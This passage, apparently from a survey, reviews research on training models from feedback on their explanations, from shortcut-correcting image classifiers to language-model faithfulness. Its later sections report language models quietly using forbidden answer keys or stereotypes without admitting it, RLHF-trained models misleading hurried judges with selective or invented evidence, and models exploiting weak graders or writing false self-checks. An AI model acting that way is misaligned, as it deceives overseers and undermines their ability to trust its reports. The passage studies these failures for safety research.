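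*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tried to make these models use the picture. It used attention maps from an earlier study in which people sharpened the parts of a blurred picture they needed to answer a question. The maps covered about 6% of the data. The method, HINT, ranks the regions of a picture by their importance to people and penalises the model for pairs of regions that its gradients rank in the opposite order.

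Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.49% to 46.73%. The explanations also improved. In a model trained on the standard version of the data, the rank correlation between regions' importance to the model and their importance to people rose from −0.09 to 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1. This correlation is still weak, but Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to base its answers on the same evidence as people.

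*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with three sets of useless maps. One set reversed the human maps, so the model learned to look wherever people had not. The other two were random, and in one of them each region's importance changed every training round.

| Maps used in training | Accuracy on VQA-CP training data | Accuracy on VQA-CP test data | Accuracy on standard validation data |
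|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Reversed | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random, changing | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

The useless maps worked as well as the human ones on the VQA-CP test. A second method, which penalises the model when irrelevant regions matter more to the right answer than relevant ones, scored 49.1% with human cues and between 49.1% and 49.2% with the useless ones. HINT models trained with human maps and with useless ones were also both right or both wrong on about 90% to 92% of the test questions.

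Shrestha and colleagues explain this as regularization, which here means anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. A penalty for looking at the wrong region disrupts what the model has learned, including the habit of answering "yellow". Losing that habit raises accuracy on VQA-CP, where it leads to wrong answers, but lowers accuracy on the standard data, where yellow is still a good guess. The first and last columns of the table fit this account, since every kind of map lowered accuracy on the training data and on the standard validation data. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on the standard data, but for that test they also trained on all the questions that had no maps.

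If this account is right, a penalty without any maps should work too. Shrestha and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the model to score every answer zero, correct or not. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9%, slightly higher than HINT achieved with human maps.

Models trained on the human maps did rely on a relevant region more often than models trained on the useless maps, but even with HINT they did so for only 29.76% of their correct answers. So the feedback improved the explanations a little, and the decisions improved for a different reason. Anyone who looked only at the two scores would have thought that one improvement caused the other.

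### Two replies to the random maps

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and looked for a method that does learn from the maps. In addition to the usual training, they trained the model to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, to be unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones, to give the unimportant regions no weight, and to produce a heat map that resembles the human one. This raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, by up to 4.7 points on one unfamiliar test, and random maps did not produce the improvement. The result directly answers Shrestha and colleagues, although it supports the general idea of learning from the maps rather than HINT's original result.

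Ying and colleagues also found that individual answers were more accurate when the explanation was both plausible and faithful, but not when it was only plausible. This correlation does not prove that better explanations caused the better answers, but it suggests why a model can learn to produce humanlike maps without making better decisions.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found a fault in how researchers had tested all these methods. The models usually receive a list of objects that another network has detected in the picture, rather than the picture itself. If that network misses the bananas or mistakes them for a lemon, nothing on the list contains the right evidence. In the paper's main dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the information needed to answer them. Researchers also usually match people's marks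 to the listed objects by position, so an object that happens to overlap the bananas counts as relevant. This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, when only 2.6 were.

They repaired the training data by adding the missing objects and marking only those whose identity also matched. The next table shows by how many percentage points the feedback changed accuracy on questions with unfamiliar answer frequencies. Each figure compares a model trained with feedback on explanations to one trained on the same objects without it.

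| | VisFIS | HINT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training, all test questions | +0.9 | −1.4 |
| Repaired training, all test questions | +3.3 | +1.1 |
| Repaired training, only test questions with complete information | +6.3 | +1.6 |

The methods looked better under these conditions. As a control, VisFIS was also trained on the repaired objects with marks matched by position alone, and its accuracy in the last row fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. The objects were the same, so better marks must account for the difference, which would be surprising if the marks only acted as regularization.

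But these marks came from a database that lists the objects in each picture, and a program generated the questions from the same database. When Reich and Schultz tried the same repair with human attention maps, they found no consistent benefit. VisFIS again improved the explanations strongly without reliably improving the answers. Reich and Schultz caution that this test was less favourable because the object labels for those pictures were sparse and the questions called for more common sense. So far, the best evidence that the content of such marks matters comes from unusually exact marks, not from the human maps that HINT used.

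### When a gradient penalty leaves the shortcut in place

All of these methods can fail if a small gradient does not mean a small influence. Suppose that a skin classifier uses the ruler through a curve instead of a simple weight. With r = 1 if there is a ruler and r = −1 if there is not, the network adds this amount to its score for melanoma:

3 × (3r − r³) / 2

This adds 3 with a ruler and subtracts 3 without one, exactly as a weight of 3 would. But the slope of the curve is 4.5 × (1 − r²), which is zero at r = 1 and r = −1. In the photographs, r takes only those two values, so the right-reasons penalty is also zero. The network therefore passes the check on its explanation while keeping the whole shortcut. If the lesion has a weight of 3, removing the ruler still lowers the probability for a melanoma from 0.998 to 0.5.

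A neural network can do this, but a linear model cannot because its slope is the same everywhere. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that penalties on local explanations therefore work only if training also forces the network to be very smooth, which reduces accuracy. They recommend changing the irrelevant features during training and requiring the decision to stay the same. In the example, removing the ruler from a melanoma photograph would expose the shortcut. CAIPI's altered copies work on a similar principle, which may help explain why Dembinsky and colleagues found that altered images improved accuracy more than constraints on attributions did.

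Tao and Shokri made new test images, instead of using heat maps, to check what their networks had learned. These images follow the same rule but look different. For networks trained to tell which way a triangle points, they cut a vertical slice from the middle of each triangle, which leaves a pentagon pointing the same way. For the drawings of foxes and cats, they kept only the triangular or round heads.

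| Training images | Test images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Their reward for right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 triangles | Pentagons | 71.3% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| 100 triangles | Pentagons | 67.3% | 60.5% | 85.5% |
| 50 foxes and cats | Heads only | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | Heads only | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

The penalty did worse than labels alone in three of these four tests, whereas Friedrich and colleagues found that the same penalty almost completely removed the effect of the patches. In their experiments on digits and clothing, the network had a mask for every training image and only had to ignore one known patch. In the triangle tests, it had to find the right rule from a few dozen examples, and a list of areas to ignore helped little.

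### Three clues and one correction

A penalty can also work as intended and still leave the classifier with as many errors as before. Dermatologists sometimes mark the skin beside a lesion with a surgical pen. Suppose that every training photograph of a suspicious lesion also shows a ruler and an ink mark, and that photographs of benign moles show neither. The classifier works like the earlier two-feature model, with the ink mark as a third feature.

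Only the total of the three weights affects the score on these photographs. With a total of 6, weight regularization favours an equal division, so the classifier learns weights of 2, 2 and 2. The dermatologist then notices the ruler on a heat map and marks it as irrelevant, and a strong penalty reduces that weight to 0. The other two weights must now add up to 6. She would like the lesion to get all of it, but neither the labels nor her feedback includes that information. Regularization again favours an equal division, so the weights become 3 for the lesion, 0 for the ruler and 3 for the ink mark.

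| Melanoma photographed with | Probability before the correction (2, 2, 2) | After she marks the ruler (3, 0, 3) | After she also marks the ink (6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler and ink mark | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Ink mark only | 0.88 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Ruler only | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

The probability rises from 0.88 to 0.998 when only the ruler is absent, and falls from 0.88 to 0.5 when only the ink mark is absent. Before the correction, the classifier got three of the four kinds of photograph right. Afterwards it gets two right and is undecided about the other two. If we treat an undecided case as a coin toss and the four kinds are equally common, it makes the same number of mistakes on average as before but on different patients, which is a simple case of error shifting.

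The correction clearly helps in a clinic that uses ink but no rulers, but it does harm in one that uses rulers but no ink. The explanation improves in both clinics. The lesion's share of the total weight rises from a third to a half, which would raise an overlap score like the one in the gender study.

If the dermatologist sees the ink mark in the new heat maps and flags it too, the lesion is the only clue left and all the errors in the table disappear. Correcting one clue at a time can therefore work if she continues until no shortcut is left. It would fail if she saw that the ruler was gone from the map after the first correction and stopped there.

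Something similar happened with real photographs when Friedrich and colleagues penalised a network for using the coloured patches in the skin-lesion collection. A heat map from the corrected network highlighted the dark corners of the picture, a shortcut they had not known about. They fairly present this as an advantage of interactive training, because the first correction helped them discover the second fault. But they only show example heat maps and don't measure whether the network used the corners more than before. The correction may have increased the network's reliance on the corners, as with the ink mark, or only made an existing reliance easier to see. The bird classifier of Bontempelli and colleagues that switched from tree branches to a chain is a similar case.

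Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more systematically in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. One of their datasets contains images of city and country cars in which the researchers could separately control two shortcuts, the background and another object in the scene. They found that methods designed to remove shortcuts often reduced a model's reliance on one and increased its reliance on the other. These methods did not use feedback on explanations, so the result does not measure how often the dermatologist's corrections would backfire. But those corrections could backfire for the same reason. If several clues predict the label and training penalizes the use of one, the model is more likely to rely on the others.

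Rewarding the network for using the right region would not necessarily prevent this, since it can also keep using the shortcuts. Friedrich and colleagues thought HINT's heat maps for the lesions looked better than those of the gradient penalty, but they still recommend combining a reward with a penalty.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All this depends on somebody noticing the next shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that many methods for removing shortcuts require people to know about them beforehand, which makes detection a crucial first step. Teso and colleagues regard explanations as the natural tool for detection. They say that without explanations, standard evaluation cannot easily identify a model that relies on a misleading clue.

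The sugar-beet experiment supports them, but under favourable conditions. The researchers were already suspicious of the network, and the agar was a large, visible area that any biologist could recognize as irrelevant.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on artificial clues, so they knew what each model used. Then they examined whether heat maps, scores for named concepts, or lists of influential training examples would reveal the clue to someone who did not know what to look for. None of these explanations was effective, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background.

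A heat map would not reveal a blur, because a blurred background occupies the same place as a sharp one. The dermatologist might see some colour around the lesion and conclude that the classifier is examining the surrounding skin. Concept scores have a different weakness, which is that somebody has to think of "blur" as a concept before the system can report it.

An explanation map may miss a clue that the network relies on, even one that people can see in the image. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, the uncorrected digit network got 78.9% of the test images right, against 98.8% for a network trained without patches, so it clearly relied on the patches. In their example, the maps from two other methods highlighted the corner with the patch, but the Grad-CAM map did not, so a person who saw only that map would have approved the explanation.

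Adebayo and colleagues also found the opposite error. Some heat maps indicated that a model relied on an artificial clue when it did not. A person who trusted such a map would try to correct a fault that didn't exist, and the penalty could make the classifier rely less on evidence it was using properly.

Numerical checks on a model's reasons have not solved the problem either. Ying and colleagues tested whether passing such checks on familiar data predicts that a model will also do well on unfamiliar data. The checks included whether a model stays accurate when it sees only the important regions and whether its answer stays the same when unimportant regions change. The checks did not improve on predictions made from accuracy on familiar data alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that there is not yet a good replacement for testing a model on data that differs from its training set.

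## When does feedback make explanations more convincing but less truthful?

Suppose a language model receives the problem about Mia's pencils with an answer key. It can work out that 4 × 12 − 9 = 39, or it can take 39 from the key and write out the same calculation. The two responses are identical, so a judge who sees only the question and the response has to give them the same score. Such a judge can reward a plausible explanation but cannot check whether it is faithful.

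This does little harm if nobody minds how the model gets its answer. But if the instructions forbid using the key, a response loses points for using it only if it admits doing so. Preference training can therefore teach the model to keep using the key without mentioning it. This would be a case of error shifting, because the model still breaks the rule but nobody can see this in the response.

A language model's explanation is just more output. As with the skin classifier's written explanations, nothing forces it to match the process that produced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly argues that when language models write out their reasoning only because a prompt asks for it, that reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output.

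### Forbidden solutions and gender stereotypes

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) used two tasks to test whether feedback makes explanations more convincing but less truthful. In one, a model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" that contains the solution to that problem, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In the other, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. The prompt asks the model not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

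The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and a smaller Llama model gave similar results. Two existing reward models supplied the scores. Another language model checked whether each explanation mentioned using the solution or the stereotype.

To find out what the model really used, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the cue and asked again. They swapped the forbidden solution for one to an unrelated problem, and the profession for a neutral word such as "person". If accuracy falls without the solution, the model must have been using it, and its explanations should mention this about as often as it happens. Even before any preference training, the explanations mentioned it far less often. In one comparison, accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the solution than without it, but the share of explanations that mentioned using it differed by only 1.6 points.

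The researchers then had the model write up to 16 responses to each question and used the larger reward model to pick the best. This leaves the language model unchanged, so it isolates what the reward model scores highly. The paper gives the gaps between results with and without the cue, and the two "cue removed" rows in the table are calculated from those gaps by subtraction.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
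|---|---|---|
| Algebra: right answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: right answers, cue removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Algebra: explanations that admit using the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers, cue removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Pronouns: explanations that admit using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The pronoun results are the clearer evidence. Choosing by reward hardly changed the answers when the sentence didn't mention a profession, but when it did, stereotyped answers rose by almost 16 points and admissions by only 7.

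The more dramatic rise in algebra, from 75.2% to 93.6%, is not a sign of more copying. Accuracy rose even more, by about 22 points, when the forbidden solution was missing, so the reward model was probably just good at picking out right answers. But the forbidden solution still raised accuracy by 15 points at the end, and fewer than 2% of the explanations mentioned it.

### Giving the reward model evidence about the cue

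Ferreira and colleagues' remedy uses the cue-removal check during training. A program has the language model answer each question again without the cue. If the answer changes, the program adds an admission to the original response, such as a statement that the language model used the solutions part of the math book. The reward model then scores the response with this admission included, whether or not the language model made one itself.

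The broad version adds the admission whenever the two answers differ, while the narrow version adds it only if the answer with the cue was right (or stereotyped) and the answer without the cue was not. The narrow version is more precise but requires knowing which answer the cue favours. Neither version requires retraining the reward model.

The researchers tested the remedy by training the language model with direct preference optimization. For each question, the model wrote ten responses and learned to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the answer followed the cue, the explanation did not mention the cue, and the answer changed when the cue was removed. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations, averaged over three runs.

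| Training | Algebra, smaller reward model | Algebra, larger reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| Ordinary reward | 25.7% | 27.2% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Broad remedy | 24.5% | 28.3% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Narrow remedy | 22.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 12.3% |

Ordinary preference training clearly made explanations less faithful in only one of these four columns. The effect was larger when the researchers took the majority answer from 16 responses. The share for algebra rose from 27.2% to about 34% with both reward models, while the share for pronouns rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but fell to 9.8% with the smaller one. Preference training can evidently make explanations less faithful, but the size of the effect depends on the reward model, and with some there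 may be no effect.

The remedy nearly halved the rate for pronouns and made little difference in algebra. The paper's reward scores suggest why. The reward model scored right answers higher than wrong ones even when the response admitted using the solutions. To illustrate with invented numbers, it might give 10 points for a right answer with no admission, 7 for a right answer with one, and 2 for a wrong answer.

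| What the model does | Score on a problem it can solve | Score on a problem it cannot solve |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the solutions | 10 | 2 |
| Copies and admits it | 7 | 7 |
| Copies without mentioning it, ordinary reward | 10 | 10 |
| Copies without mentioning it, with the remedy | 10 | 7 |

On the hard problems, the remedy removes the advantage of not mentioning the solutions, but copying still earns 7 points and an honest failure earns only 2. On the easier problems, the answer is the same with and without the cue, so the program adds nothing. To discourage copying altogether, a correct answer that admits copying would have to score lower than a wrong answer. The remedy probably worked better in the pronoun task because there is no correct answer there to make up for the penalty.

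The remedy also requires someone to know the cue in advance and be able to remove it. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult when a cue is subtle, and they tested only two controlled tasks. They suggest having one language model look for listed attributes, such as gender or profession, and another rewrite the prompt without them. This could save work, but it would still miss a cue that nobody listed, like the unsuspected shortcuts in photographs. Even if removing a cue changes the answer, that doesn't prove the cue influenced the original answer, because a language model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next.

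### Approval of wrong answers

Ferreira and colleagues used reward models in place of people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human judges. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. A judge then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and a judge had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The judges were 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students who could program for the second.

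For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward that imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments, and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two language models. They rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
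|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that judges approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% | Rise of 18.3 points |

The models' answers barely improved, so almost none of the extra approval was deserved. In the first column, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Judges told the researchers that the trained models sometimes supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

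The time limit probably explains some of this. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), far too much to read carefully in three minutes, so the judges had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But the reward in the first column came from people who had judged without a time limit, so the model learned to persuade hurried readers even though the feedback it was trained on was more careful.

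The programming result has a similar explanation. The judges' decisions correlated more strongly with the reward for passing two simple tests (0.59) than with whether the program worked (0.49). A model trained on this kind of approval will learn to pass the checks people make, but the errors they don't check for will remain.

These experiments used language models with about 7 billion parameters, which are much weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. But the incentive exists for models of any size whenever wrong answers can win approval, and stronger models may give people work that is harder to judge.

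### Predicting a model's other answers

A truthful explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and readers use the explanation to predict its answers to related questions. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, readers should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation's precision is the share of these predictions that match the model's actual answers.

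OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to get a BLT, a sandwich made with bacon, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it misled readers about how the model would answer the second question.

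Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, precision was about 80%. Precision was not much higher when the models reasoned before answering than when they answered first and explained afterward. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can at least detect a very bad explanation.

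Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings of an explanation's plausibility did not correlate with its precision. They conclude that training models to win human approval may not make the models' explanations more useful for predicting their behaviour, though they did not train a model to check this. The people who read the explanations also disagreed fairly often about what an explanation implied, which would make a real correlation harder to detect.

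One weakness of the test is that readers might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) deals with this by having people and language models predict the answers twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The difference shows what the explanation contributes.

Developers now also test the monitorability of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines this as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, and the property might be whether the model cheated on a task. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a summary of this research, describes some tests that resemble the cue-removal check, in which researchers make a controlled change to the input and see whether a monitor can detect its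 effect in the reasoning. In April 2026, OpenAI released many of the tests so that other developers could report results for their own models.

These tests require less than full faithfulness, because reasoning can omit much of what produced an answer and still reveal that the model cheated. For safety, revealing cheating may be more useful than full faithfulness, and it is easier to measure.

### A separate reward for an honest account

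In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, a model lost points for admitting that it had broken a rule. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After a model answers, it is asked for a second output, called a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn full reward for confessing honestly without losing any reward for its answer.

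In one example, the task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but some counts were false. The first sentence, marked "12", has 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases rather than of the violations, so it understates how often the model failed to confess after breaking an instruction. If the model broke an instruction in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations.

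A model can also learn to exploit the reward model that scores its confessions. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, and their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all of its violations.

The theory behind confessions is that an honest account is usually easier to produce than a false one coherent enough to convince a judge. Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. The theory is plausible for violations that leave clear evidence, such as a false word count. It would be less convincing if a judge's mistakes consistently favoured a particular false story, because telling that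 story might then be the easiest way to get a high score.

Confessions also have a narrower purpose than explanations, since they report whether a model followed its instructions, not what caused its answer. OpenAI says most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. The pronoun task could be difficult for this reason, since a model might be unable to tell that the word "toolmaker" had influenced its choice. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept and emphasizes that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. Honest reports of violations and of good behaviour should earn similar rewards, so the confession gives a model no reason to behave better.

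### Keeping the reasoning from graders

Another response is to leave the chain of thought unscored. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning of their most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. If graders score the reasoning, training can change what a model writes without changing what it does, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

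This policy can fail by accident. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. The company presented evidence that this did not damage monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but this doesn't show that deliberate, sustained grading would be safe.

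Hiding the reasoning from graders does not guarantee that it stays informative either. In OpenAI's December 2025 tests, reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. But in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

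The policy also conflicts with the argument for step-level feedback, which Lightman and colleagues considered safer. Graders who see only final answers would again give full marks to the pencil solution whose two mistakes cancel out.

Which consideration matters more seems to depend on what people want the reasoning for. A student reading a worked solution needs every step to be right, whether or not the model relied on it, and a grader can find errors by reading the text. But someone checking whether the model copied the answer needs the reasoning as evidence, and it is weaker evidence if training has rewarded the model for making it look good.

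A developer could try to satisfy both needs by having the model reason first and then write a separate solution for the reader. Graders would see only the solution and check its steps. This would keep most of the benefit of step-level feedback in subjects such as mathematics. But the same network writes both texts, so training on one might also affect the other. Using a step-level reward model only to choose among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, avoids that risk because it leaves the language model unchanged. The chosen explanations can still be unfaithful, though, as Ferreira and colleagues found with best-of-16 sampling.

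*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a way to train a model's reasoning without labels or a judge, so there is no grader for the model to persuade. The method rewards a chain of thought for having high mutual information with the model's output, which means that knowing the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. In models without this problem, it made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict.

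Reasoning can predict a model's answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. If a model copies 39 from an answer key and then writes a calculation that ends in 39, the calculation predicts the answer perfectly. Measuring the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer would therefore not by itself distinguish this response from an honest one. Removing the key and checking whether the answer changes could distinguish them, provided that the model could not have solved the problem without the key.

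## How reliable is the feedback that people give?

Real people seldom give the correct and complete feedback that most experiments on correcting classifiers simulated. They notice what looks odd to them, describe it loosely and ignore the rest. The explanation they are shown can also influence what they notice.

### What people comment on

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, showed people explanations of a simple classifier's predictions and invited them to comment in their own words. The classifier used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. A bar chart beside each prediction showed the five features that contributed most, such as occupation or marital status, and whether each raised or lowered the estimate. The bars came directly from the classifier's weights, so they were faithful to the classifier, although they omitted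 less important features.

Twelve people recruited online each reviewed 40 predictions. Together they wrote 258 comments on the explanations, of which 45% were too vague to use. The other 142 fell into six groups.

| Kind of comment | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change a feature's weight | 81 | Marital status should count somewhat less |
| Remove, reverse or add a feature | 28 | Divorce should not raise the estimate |
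| Compare features | 12 | Occupation should count more than marital status |
| Combine features | 10 | Working hours matter less in farming and fishing |
| Question how the features lead to the decision | 6 | Everything points to a high income, but the prediction is low |
| Notice a change between explanations | 5 | The weight for the same job keeps jumping |

Ghai and colleagues describe this feedback as incremental, incomplete, imprecise and varied. People typically commented on only one feature at a time and said whether it should count more or less, but not by how much. Some repeated a comment across profiles to keep adjusting the same weight. People also criticized different features and disagreed about whether it was fair to use features such as race and gender at all.

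Most training methods cannot use most of these comments. CAIPI and the right-reasons penalty accept only the comment that a feature should not count, which covers part of the second group. Someone would have to convert "somewhat less" into a number, and a mask cannot represent that working hours matter in some jobs but not in others.

The comments also depended on what the chart displayed. A second group, who saw predictions without explanations, wrote mostly about people's jobs. Those who saw the chart commented on a wider range of features, but only one person asked for a feature that it didn't show. If a skin classifier's display listed only its top five clues and the ruler ranked sixth, a dermatologist would probably not object to the ruler.

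### Do explanations improve people's labels?

The comments came from a larger experiment on active learning, in which a model selects the cases it is least certain about for a person to label. Ghai and colleagues divided 36 people into three equal groups. One group saw only the census profile, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the profile, the prediction and the chart. Everyone first practised on 20 profiles and saw the answers afterwards.

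Each person then taught two versions of the model, with 20 labels for each. The early version had started from two labelled examples. The late version had already learned from 200 more, all correctly labelled.

| What people saw | Labels that matched the model's prediction (early / late) | Correct labels (early / late) | Change in the model's accuracy, in points (early / late) |
|---|---|---|---|
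| Profile only | 55.0% / 47.9% | 66.7% / 54.2% | +13.7 / +0.1 |
| Profile and prediction | 58.3% / 55.8% | 62.1% / 58.8% | +11.7 / +0.2 |
| Profile, prediction and explanation | 62.9% / 60.0% | 63.3% / 55.0% | +11.8 / −0.2 |

The explanations did not measurably improve the model's learning. People who saw them agreed with the model more often but were not noticeably more accurate. With the late model, their labels matched its predictions 12 percentage points more often than the labels of people who saw only the profile, but were correct less than one point more often. With twelve people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

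The effect seems to have depended on how much people knew. Among people who had done well in the practice round, those who saw explanations gave better labels than those who saw only predictions. Among people who had done badly, explanations made the labels worse and led people to accept more of the model's mistakes. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people's judgement stays close to the first answer they see. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups were very small and the result for accepted mistakes was only just significant (p = 0.05).

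Letting a model select the cases it is uncertain about can also mean collecting feedback where that feedback is least reliable. People labelled only 54% to 59% of the late model's cases correctly, when guessing would give 50%. By that stage the model had high confidence on the easy profiles and selected only the hard ones, which were hard for people too.

People in the third group also rated each explanation. They gave higher ratings when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong. But among the predictions that people had accepted, the ratings did not help to distinguish right ones from wrong ones. Ghai and colleagues suspect that people seldom accept a decision while faulting the reason for it. If so, people may rarely reject the reason for a correct decision, which is the feedback that explanatory interactive learning needs most.

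Explanations did help people judge how far the model had progressed. In the group that saw explanations, trust in deploying the model averaged 2.42 out of 5 for the early version and 2.99 for the late one. The other two groups did not adjust their trust in this way, although the late version was clearly better. This matters because the person giving feedback often has to decide when to stop.

### When people adopt the machine's reasons

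People's reasons are supposed to contain knowledge that the model lacks. Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, tested whether seeing an AI's explanation changes those reasons. They randomly assigned people to give feedback on an image classifier's predictions with or without seeing its explanations. The explanations made people more engaged but also made their reasons more similar to the AI's. The size of this second effect varied with confidence.

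When a person gives a reason more similar to the AI's after seeing it, her agreement is less informative, because she might have given a different reason on her own. But adopting the AI's reason could also improve her feedback if the AI has found good evidence that she overlooked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skin classifier makes 100 correct diagnoses and relies on a ruler in 20 of them. A dermatologist who forms her own view before seeing the heat map notices the ruler in 16 of the 20 cases and approves 84 explanations, of which 4 are wrong. A dermatologist who starts from the heat map is more likely to find a medical reason to accept it. She notices the ruler in only 8 cases and approves 92 explanations, of which 12 are wrong. Wrong explanations rise from about 5% to 13% of those approved, and the classifier receives half as many corrections. The second dermatologist's judgements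 also agree with the maps more often, so a researcher who measures plausibility by that agreement would record an improvement even though the classifier has not changed.

Adding more reviewers would not necessarily solve this, because the same persuasive map could mislead all of them. Three dermatologists who each independently miss 20% of the faults would all miss a given fault only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if their mistakes coincide, the second and third opinions add little.

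People may also not examine an explanation at all. In an online study of decision support, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. This might help explain why, in the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, about a third of the people who could correct a model's concepts never did. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) investigates the danger that an incorrect explanation for correct advice impairs people's own reasoning, even after they stop working with the AI. If this happened during training, people giving feedback would become less reliable with each unfaithful explanation they accepted.

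### Does the order of good and bad explanations matter?

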